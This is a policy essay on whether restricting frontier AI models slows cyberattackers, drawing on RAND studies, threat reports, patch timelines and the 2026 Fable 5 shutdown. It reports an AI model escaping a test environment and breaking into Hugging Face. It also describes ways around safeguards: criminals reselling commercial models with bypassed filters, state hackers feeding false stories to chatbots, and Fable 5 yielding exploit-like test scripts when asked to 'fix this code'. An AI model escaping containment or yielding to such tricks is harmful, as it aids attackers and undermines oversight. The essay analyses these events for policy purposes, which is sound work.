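The expert needs a payoff above $100,000 to break even and therefore targets large companies, while the agent breaks even at $2,500. Although 98% of the agent's attempts fail, 10,000 attempts produce 200 break-ins and a profit of $100,000.

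With margins this thin, a model that doubles the success rate makes the profit seven times as large, which is a good reason to keep it from criminals. The thin margins also mean that defences don't have to be perfect, because anything that adds more than $10 to the cost of an attempt makes the attacks lose money.

Lennart Maschmeyer, who doubts that AI makes elite state hackers much more effective, also expects small and medium-sized firms to be the most attractive targets for attackers who use it. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, he argues that AI agents are fast but easy to notice. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model took about 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face detected it almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. A small firm may have nobody watching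 its network, so it might not notice a similar attack.

### What can novices already do?

RAND, a US research institute, has tested this twice. The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial for AISI with 157 participants, from novices to people with technical training. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three multi-step practice attacks. Half could use chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other half had no AI.

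The chatbots made little difference. Novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish the easiest attack than novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Most of the differences in the study were small enough to be due to chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, even with AI and eight hours to work. Novices got the most help at the beginning, when the chatbot taught them the basics or encouraged them to continue.

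The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reached a very different result. It tested Claude Code on the same challenges, using two models that anyone could buy, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers mostly intervened only when a program got stuck.

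The models had improved since the trial, and Claude Code could run commands itself, whereas the people with chatbots had to carry out each step. The study can't show how much each change contributed. This matters for a policy of delay because withholding the next model doesn't stop agents from making existing models more useful.

The second study had no new participants, either. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts, so the result shows what the agent can do with simple instructions, not how many real novices would install it, choose a victim and avoid getting caught. The practice systems also had no defenders, and every challenge had a solution. Once, a model saved time by using what a different model had left behind on a target, so some of the recorded times may be too short. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could similarly get back into real systems whose owners had only partly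 cleaned up after an earlier attack.

Agents have done worse when they had to search widely. SC Media reported a comparison, using older models, in which an agent spent an hour on one target and used its tools about 500 times without finding a way in. A human analyst searched more broadly, found an administration page that still had its default password, and got in within about five minutes.

Even with these limits, Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Opus 4.6 was already on sale when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so restricting Mythos Preview couldn't prevent these break-ins. The restriction could still keep novices from getting the kind of exploit that Opus 4.6 rarely managed to write and that Mythos Preview wrote overnight for Anthropic engineers without security training.

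### Ability without training

Bruce Schneier is concerned about who the new attackers will be as well as how many. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, he points out that any doctor could poison somebody without leaving a trace and any bridge engineer could blow up a bridge. Few do, in his view, because the years of training that give people these skills also teach them a professional code. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht warned a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. "Script kiddies", who attack with tools that other people wrote, never went through that professional training, and AI gives many more people the ability to attack without it.

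Schneier offers no data for this claim, and ransomware gangs and state hackers show that plenty of skilled people have no such scruples. Some of the restraint he describes may come from good salaries, since somebody who can break into a bank can also earn a living protecting one. Whether the restraint comes from scruples or salaries, unskilled newcomers would probably have less of it. Some would also attack without expecting a profit, such as a teenager with a grudge against a school.

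Schneier does not conclude that developers should withhold their models. He expects people to share models that run on their own computers and have no safeguards, so he thinks monitoring commercial models would gain "a few months at best". He means this as a criticism, but Anthropic hoped to gain about that much time from Project Glasswing. He also considers small open models as good as frontier ones, which the tests of long attacks contradict.

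### Has there been a surge in attacks?

Saxe argued on July 1, 2026 that successful attacks had not increased in the way supporters of restriction implied they should if public models were so useful to criminals. He said AI that can write convincing phishing messages had been available for a few years without transforming crime. He cited threat reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In his reading, they all pointed to AI mostly improving existing tactics, especially researching targets and tricking people.

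Later figures are less reassuring. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. According to a news story about the study (Greig, 2026), attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by roughly two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18. Software makers and researchers also disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities in August as in January.

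Google's analysts attribute the increase mainly to attackers using known flaws faster, and they saw no flood of new zero-days. In one case, an AI agent from the security firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. These attackers didn't need a model that could find the flaw, because a defender had already found it. Google did count 22 zero-day exploits in August, against an average of 8 a month in 2025, but one month is too little to establish a trend.

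Microsoft's figures cover July 2025 to June 2026, so they end before the summer increase. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that attackers got in through internet-facing applications in 24% of incidents, up from 15% the year before, and through phishing in 23%, up from 7%. These shares would also rise if other kinds of attack became rarer. In a summary of the same data, Microsoft (2026) says that few attacks were run mainly by AI and that people still directed most complex ones.

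| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, per month | 11 (2025) | 18 (January to August) |
| Zero-day exploits, per month | 8 (2025) | 22 (August only) |
| Share of incidents that began with an internet-facing application | 15% (year to June 2025) | 24% (year to June 2026) |
| Share of incidents that began with phishing | 7% (year to June 2025) | 23% (year to June 2026) |

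Google and Microsoft both sell security services, so they have some commercial interest in the threat appearing to grow. Microsoft's statement that AI-run attacks were rare is more credible because it goes against that interest. Saxe was therefore right that AI had mostly sped up familiar attacks, but the rise in exploited flaws since he wrote is too large to dismiss. That rise doesn't show how many organisations attackers broke into, since they could use a single flaw against any number of victims.

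### What criminals have done with AI

Individual cases also became more serious during 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed criminals had built with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular server-management tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred from the code's textbook layout, explanatory comments and invented severity score that a model had written it. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many systems, but Google's warning to the software's maker may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered them too.

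Another criminal needed less than six hours to build and launch an operation that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials. CyberInsider reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and set up AI agents there to scan other targets, fix errors and change internet addresses. The methods were old, but a person no longer had to supervise each step. As of September, Google had not seen anyone attack real targets with a system that found and exploited zero-days entirely by itself.

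By November, an attacker had automated the easier task of exploiting flaws that already had patches. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server its operator had left open to the internet. A program on the server compared popular web applications before and after each patch to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it. The operator wrote notes in Russian and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The FBI warned that attackers had been using the ARTEX tool against banks, hospitals, energy companies and others since at least August.

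Many of these attacks are still crude. Google says the new tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. It says defenders also face many AI-written exploits that don't work. In early July, the security firm Sysdig identified the first documented case of automated ransomware, which it named JADEPUFFER. Microsoft has seen similar attacks, which consistently began with internet-facing services running software with known flaws. Patching that software would probably have stopped many of them, whichever model the attacker had.

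### Attacks that nobody sees

The threat reports include only attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose analysts detect half of 1,000 break-ins one year and a quarter of 2,000 the next. They count 500 both times, although the real number has doubled. So if AI shifts attacks towards small firms, which often have no one to notice or report a break-in, the lack of a surge in the reports is weak evidence that attacks haven't surged.

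The recorded increase in exploited flaws can also overstate the real one. Defenders use AI to look for intruders, so part of the increase may come from better detection. Noisy AI agents are also easier to spot, at least on monitored networks.

The published cases are also unlikely to be typical, so although they are good evidence that criminals use these methods, they are poor evidence of how often. Investigators learned about the Russian-language operation because its operator left a server exposed, and they found the Chinese servers in Hong Kong in a similar way. A more careful attacker running an open-weight model on a private machine might leave nothing for an AI company to see.

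The timing of the attacks doesn't settle the argument over delay either. Critics can point out that attacks increased even while developers were restricting their strongest models, but supporters can reply that the increase would have been worse without the restrictions. Nobody has observed a comparable period in which criminals had unrestricted access to a model like Mythos Preview.

### Criminals do use closed models

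Criminals also use monitored models, as Chinese state spies did with Claude. This evidence contradicts Saxe's view that attackers won't rely heavily on such models. Google's May report describes services that sell anonymous access to the best commercial models. These services register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and switch to a new account when the developer blocks the old one. The Russian-language program could use several frontier models as well as models on the operator's own machine.

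Some supposedly independent criminal AI models are actually commercial ones. In February, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground AI service, was advertised as having its own model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. Google also found a criminal system that had collected more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys, including some for AI services.

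Criminals would be unlikely to go to this trouble if free models were equally useful. Their behaviour suggests that withholding a better closed model would deny them something they want, which supports delay. But because they use closed models, developers can watch some of them at work and cut them off, which supports releasing the model with monitoring. Delay and safeguards would both have achieved less if criminals had avoided closed models, as Saxe expected.

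### What a delay adds when open-weight models are free

Once a good open-weight model exists, withholding a better one denies attackers only the better model's extra capability. That capability adds little for criminals who exploit old flaws, as the cheap Firefox attacks written with GLM-5.3 suggest. It adds more for attacks that need a zero-day or many steps in a row, where open-weight models were about half a year behind in 2026.

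Novices may have to wait longer than skilled criminals, because somebody has to combine the open model with tools and make the result easy to use. But a thriving market already does this. Microsoft's full *Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes criminals who specialise in stealing passwords, selling access to hacked networks or writing malware, and who sell their services to others. Tools like ARTEX are also free to download. Commey's assumption that opportunists have few substitutes therefore looks too strong for attacks on unpatched systems.

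A delay holds back criminals and unskilled attackers less as open-weight models improve. After six or seven months, a criminal can probably download something close to the withheld model, so a longer delay would do little more to hold back criminals or states that rely on downloads.

### Can safeguards do the same job?

Filters on a released model hold back attackers who can't get past them about as much as a delay would. A delay holds back more attackers only to the extent that some can get past the filters, so the choice between a delay and a filtered release depends on how often the filters fail.

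The RAND trial gives a rough idea of how safeguards worked on ordinary users in 2025. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The refusals slowed people down without reliably stopping them. The trial used models from before Fable 5, whose separate filters are much stricter, so it probably understates what current safeguards can do. In the second RAND study, Opus 4.6 helped with every challenge, but these were exercises that security students also use, and a model that refused them would be less useful for training defenders.

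Getting around safeguards takes some skill, so they should hold back novices in particular. Google has seen state-backed hackers try false stories on its Gemini model much like the one that worked on Claude. Services like Xanthorox weaken the protection against novices because one skilled person can find a trick and sell it to many customers who couldn't have found it themselves. But these services are easier to disrupt than an open-weight model, because a developer that discovers the trick can block it for everybody at once and close the accounts, though the customers keep any exploits they have already made.

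Imperfect safeguards can still reduce large-scale crime. In the break-even example, if blocked accounts and failed requests added $20 to the cost of each attempt, the $10 profit would become a $10 loss. But this works only while the closed model is clearly better than the free ones, because otherwise criminals will switch to those. Attackers motivated by a grudge or a desire to vandalize are harder to deter by raising costs.

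A filtered release hurts defenders less than a delay does, because they can use the new model for everything the filters allow. Strong filters should also provide most of the protection against unskilled attackers that a delay does. A short delay still makes sense when a developer's filters aren't good enough yet, which was Amodei's reason for the pause in November.

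## How fast do defenders turn access into fixed systems?

A head start helps defenders only if they can repair their systems before it ends. Losing access to a model also does them little harm if they couldn't have fixed the flaws it found. In 2026, models found flaws much faster than most defenders could fix them. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for only 629. Yet Mozilla, which employs people to maintain its code, fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser.

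### From a suspected flaw to a repaired system

Confirming that a flaw is real takes time, even before anyone writes a patch. Six outside security firms check the flaws that Anthropic's models find, and the company says this human review limits how many it can report. Anthropic said in May that writing a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. That average can include only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

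A finished patch then usually waits for the software's next release, so that the maintainers can test all their changes together. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, planned releases for September 2 and October 14, six weeks apart. They had brought the October release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw, so the wait can be longer (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

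Defenders take about 63 days on average to install a patch after its release, according to a 2025 figure from Edgescan. Landolt and colleagues base the nine-week rollout in their game on this figure.

Adding these times gives a rough idea of how long a head start has to be. The table assumes that a patch is equally likely to be ready at any point in a six-week release cycle, so the average wait for the next release is three weeks.

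| Stage | Days at present | Days if AI writes the patch at once | Days if installation is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a patch | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Wait for the next release | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Install it | 63 | 63 | 32 |
| Total | 98 | 84 | 67 |

The figures come from different kinds of software, and the count starts only after someone confirms the flaw. Even so, they suggest that with a head start of 168 days, the best delay in the two-vulnerability game, the average system would get fixes in time only for flaws that defenders confirm in the first ten weeks.

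An average also doesn't show how long the slowest systems take to patch. If organisations installed patches at a constant rate with an average of 63 days, about a quarter of systems would still be vulnerable after 90 days.

Installation can go much faster when a few companies run most of the systems. In April 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, software that hosting companies use to manage their customers' websites. webhosting.today (2026) reported that the number of servers showing signs of a break-in fell from 44,000 on April 30 to about 2,000 on May 4, as the large hosting companies finished patching. But the patch came late for many servers, because the flaw had been a zero-day for 64 days.

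### How a patch gives the flaw away

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the new code with the old. For example, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a flaw in how Firefox counted table rows. Firefox stored the count in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535, but a web page could contain a table with more rows than that. A patch might add a limit on the number of rows. An attacker who notices the new limit can build a table that exceeds it and try it on browsers that haven't updated.

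Comparing versions used to take skill and patience, particularly for closed-source software, where an attacker has only the compiled program to study. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could work out exploits for such software too. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, but the changed code is still public.

Defenders can have very little time to install a patch before attacks begin. On July 17, 2026, the developers of WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency patch for flaws that let anyone take over a site without a password. According to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), attackers were trying to exploit the flaws about an hour and a half later. Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher discovered the problem, says that sample exploits were circulating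 within hours and that attackers had made them effective in under two days. Both accounts can be true, since early attempts can fail.

If WordPress sites had installed the patch at Edgescan's average pace, about 3% would have had it after two days. The real share was probably far higher, because WordPress can update itself. The attackers also had more than the patch to work from, because Searchlight Cyber published its own advisory the same day, along with a tool for checking whether a site was vulnerable.

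But defenders can sometimes block an attack before a site installs the patch. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) says that on the day of the patch, the firm released a firewall rule that could block the attack on sites that hadn't updated. The full takeover also required two flaws, and WordPress 6.8 had only one of them. Blocking either flaw can therefore prevent the takeover until the site's owner installs the update.

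### What a newer model did for Firefox

Mozilla's results are the best measure of what defenders lose when they can't use the newest model. Mozilla's work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla rated 180 of these bugs high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Some of the bugs had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years.

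Several other companies in Project Glasswing told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

But Mozilla had also changed how it searched for flaws. Anthropic sent it the first flaws in February, and Mozilla built its own search system only after fixing them. In this system, Mozilla gives an AI agent one file, tells it that the file contains a flaw and asks for a test case that triggers the flaw. The agent can run the test, so it can drop suspected flaws that it fails to reproduce. Mozilla ran many copies in parallel and credits the results to both better models and this system.

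A breakdown of Mozilla's April fixes allows a fairer comparison. Mozilla shipped 423 fixes that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 of them, and other models running in the same system accounted for about 37. The ratio is still roughly eight to one, although the engineers probably used Mythos Preview for most of their searches.

Neither comparison shows how many attacks the fixes prevented. Mozilla doesn't normally write exploits to check whether a flaw is usable, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* adds that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen. A well-funded attacker might therefore already have known about some of them, which would make fixing them more valuable.

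Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, believes that such flaws are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. Defenders hadn't found them all by November, when OpenAI said its researchers had used a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find another 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox. Each new model may therefore start another round of repairs, and a defender who has to wait for the model loses time in each round.

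Defenders can do some of the preparation without the newest model. Mozilla built and tested its system with publicly available models and used them to find serious flaws. When Mythos Preview arrived, the engineers only had to swap it in. Building and testing a system this way is probably the best use defenders can make of a delay.

### Open-source flaws are piling up

Anthropic has itself searched over a thousand open-source projects, and repairs to these have gone much more slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the early figures for reports and patches, which lets readers follow the trend.

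| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch and some maintainers will decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing.

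Most of the suspected flaws haven't reached the maintainers. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94%) to be real, but only 1,862 of the firms' findings had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly, without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

The 94% also overstates how useful the reports are, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers probably won't fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside check, compared severity ratings after about five months. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

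Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when its public ledger listed only 202, and that the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. A withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false alarm, however, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and files them again, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, which shows that a finding loses value while it waits in a queue. These cases also show that different people find the same flaws, so attackers may find some of those still in the queue.

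OpenAI produced a similar surge for the Linux kernel. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. In July, they had written less than a fifth as many with GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, so an attacker would first need another way in.

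The kernel's maintainers were already busy, and each of the 588 new flaws needs a patch they will accept. TechSpot reports that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent kernel releases and that documented vulnerabilities could pass 2,000 with Linux 7.3. Most are minor or affect obsolete hardware. The maintainers responded partly by deleting a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an old telephone standard. Deleting unneeded code removes all of its flaws, including undiscovered ones.

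### curl's month without reports

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes in *The pressure* (2026) that by May 2026 his small team was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. curl runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, yet Stenberg admits that he envies projects whose disastrous bugs brought them the money to hire engineers.

Even a real report often doesn't lead to a security fix. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) went through 45 findings from an AI scan. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it described. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits also spent a week on curl, as part of a partnership with OpenAI, and listed 22 issues. A week later, the project had confirmed one as a vulnerability.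 Maintainers have to read and test every finding to learn which ones matter.

In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that anyone who found a flaw would have to wait until August 3 to report it, unless they had a paid support contract. The project also postponed its next release by two weeks, to September 2, to leave time for the backlog of reports.

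Stenberg (2026) later wrote in *What the bliss taught us* that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed neglected contributions and improved the code. No emergency arose, and several other projects took a break too. Stenberg acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the pause. An attacker who found a flaw in July would have had good reason to keep it secret.

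The pause also tested whether companies would pay for faster repairs. Anyone worried about a month without security fixes could have bought a support contract, but no new customers did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have assumed that somebody else would pay, a common problem with software that everyone can use for free.

The reports kept coming after the pause. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the serious one that had led the team to move the release date earlier.

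### The PHP emergency

The year's most public race to patch software before attackers could exploit it involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two flaws, both more than a decade old, that could let an attacker take control of a web server.

PHP's developers had known about one of the bugs since a 2024 audit. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, relays the PHP Foundation's explanation of why it took two years to fix. Each possible patch risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team decides by consensus and feared making the wrong choice. Nobody knew how to use the bug to take over a server, so the work repeatedly stopped and restarted.

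AI changed perceptions of the danger from flaws in PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Calif, a group of security researchers, used AI to build working exploits earlier in 2026 and told the PHP Foundation. The flaws drew serious attention in August, after AI companies had reviewed the code. The Next Web reported that these audits used OpenAI and Google models, so defenders didn't need Mythos Preview to discover the danger. The patches took another seven to twelve weeks from August.

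Companies that knew about the flaws had agreed to an embargo, which meant staying silent until the patches were ready for everyone. The news leaked a day before the planned date (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The Foundation blamed Chainguard, a software security company, for breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't withstand scrutiny.

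Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the patches, but a single attempt doesn't show that attackers had a working exploit. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day the patches came out, many website operators had to find out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the update had worked. Others, including the Dutch public works agency, took websites offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

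*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on a large scale soon after the patches appeared. By the next day, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. But *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen no attempts succeed, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. By October 26, attacks had worked on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of widespread break-ins.

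It is unclear whether this counts as a victory for defenders. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Fast patching, closed websites and the difficulty of the exploit may all have helped, and nobody can separate their effects. Closing websites also harms users. When Japanese banks went offline, the effect on their customers was much like that of a successful attack.

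Both sides of the dispute over delay can cite this case. Critics can argue that the flaw would have stayed near the bottom of PHP's list if defenders hadn't had AI that could write exploits. Supporters can point out that most attackers struggled with the flaws during the days when few servers had the patch. Those days might have gone worse if every attacker could have used an unrestricted model as good at exploits as Mythos Preview.

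The patches were also limited to PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that within a week, researchers had revealed another serious PHP flaw that would not get an emergency patch.

### What more access can speed up

AI access speeds up the discovery of flaws most, and the newest model makes the biggest difference at that stage. AI also helps with confirmation, because it can write a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is dangerous. That would have helped PHP's developers a lot in 2024. AI helps less in deciding which findings count as security problems, since this depends on how people use the software. At curl, the maintainers still had to do that work.

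Writing patches has sped up too, but mainly for organisations that control their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws within three weeks of it launching its Claude Security tool. At the time, it knew of 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The flaws customers patched may also have been easier to fix. Either way, organisations that own their code can fix many flaws without the newest model.

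AI developers have started to help with patches as well as reports. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) said the company had used its models to write patches for serious flaws in browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) focuses more on maintainers' workload, describing a programme in which security engineers review the AI's findings before passing them on and help write the fixes. This should shorten the queue, though a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

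PHP's developers had to choose between several patches that might each break something, and a choice like that takes experienced people and time to consult others. Money can buy some of that time. *Lack of staff and funding* (Tom's Hardware) reports that PHP has only one full-time employee. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation described its two-year delay as "a structural failure" and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but not for a maintainer's salary.

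Installing updates depends least on having the newest model. An older one can help an operator list its software and check whether an update has worked. A hospital still needs a quiet night to restart its systems, and a company with unsupported software may have to replace it. Some earlier design changes also protect systems without a patch. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole type of attack, and its logs showed AI agents repeatedly trying such attacks and failing.

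Jaya Baloo, who opposes restrictions on access, told Help Net Security that AI's greatest benefit to security will come from fixing problems faster as well as finding more of them. If that is right, a delay most hurts organisations like Mozilla, which can turn a better model into hundreds of fixes within weeks. A volunteer project that already has more reports than its maintainers can read would lose much less, and would probably gain more from another engineer than from early access to a better model.

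## What happened when defenders were cut off in 2026?

Defenders lost the help of strong AI models twice in the summer of 2026, which roughly tested the critics' predictions. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody for nearly three weeks. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use commercial models to investigate a break-in because of their safeguards. No published figures show that either episode delayed a patch or let an attack succeed, but both show how quickly a restriction can affect defenders and what they can use instead.

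### A request to fix some code

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5's filters within days of its launch on June 9. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review the researchers' paper, and she describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

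Attackers can also use a script that checks whether a flaw has been fixed. The script has to try to trigger the flaw, so on an unpatched system it works as a proof of concept. The ability to produce these had reportedly worried the White House. A model also has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could ask it to fix code in order to locate weak points (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

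On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' frontier models.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without any details of the threat (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

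The order barred only foreigners from using the two models. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone, including American defenders, whom the order still allowed to use both models. A developer that had already verified its customers might have been able to keep serving many of them.

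### The government's case

David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, made the main argument publicly. He said that Fable 5's filters separated a consumer product from the unrestricted skills of Mythos, so a way around them was hard to dismiss as minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays his account that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused.

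*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials also checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had proof. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. If the officials were right about the danger, a dangerous model remained on public sale while the discussions continued. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking the company to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

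Anthropic had helped make this case by saying for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

The government was also worried about who already had access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to the model. Such a group could have tried to copy the model's abilities through distillation. Albergotti couldn't establish how the White House had learned of this or which group it meant, and Anthropic said officials hadn't raised it in their talks about the bypass.

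Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, also report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls even before Fable 5 went on sale.

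Fears about Chinese access explain the order better than Amazon's finding does. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity filters, so a gap in Fable 5's filters was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners. The order also targeted foreigners, even though American criminals could exploit the same gap.

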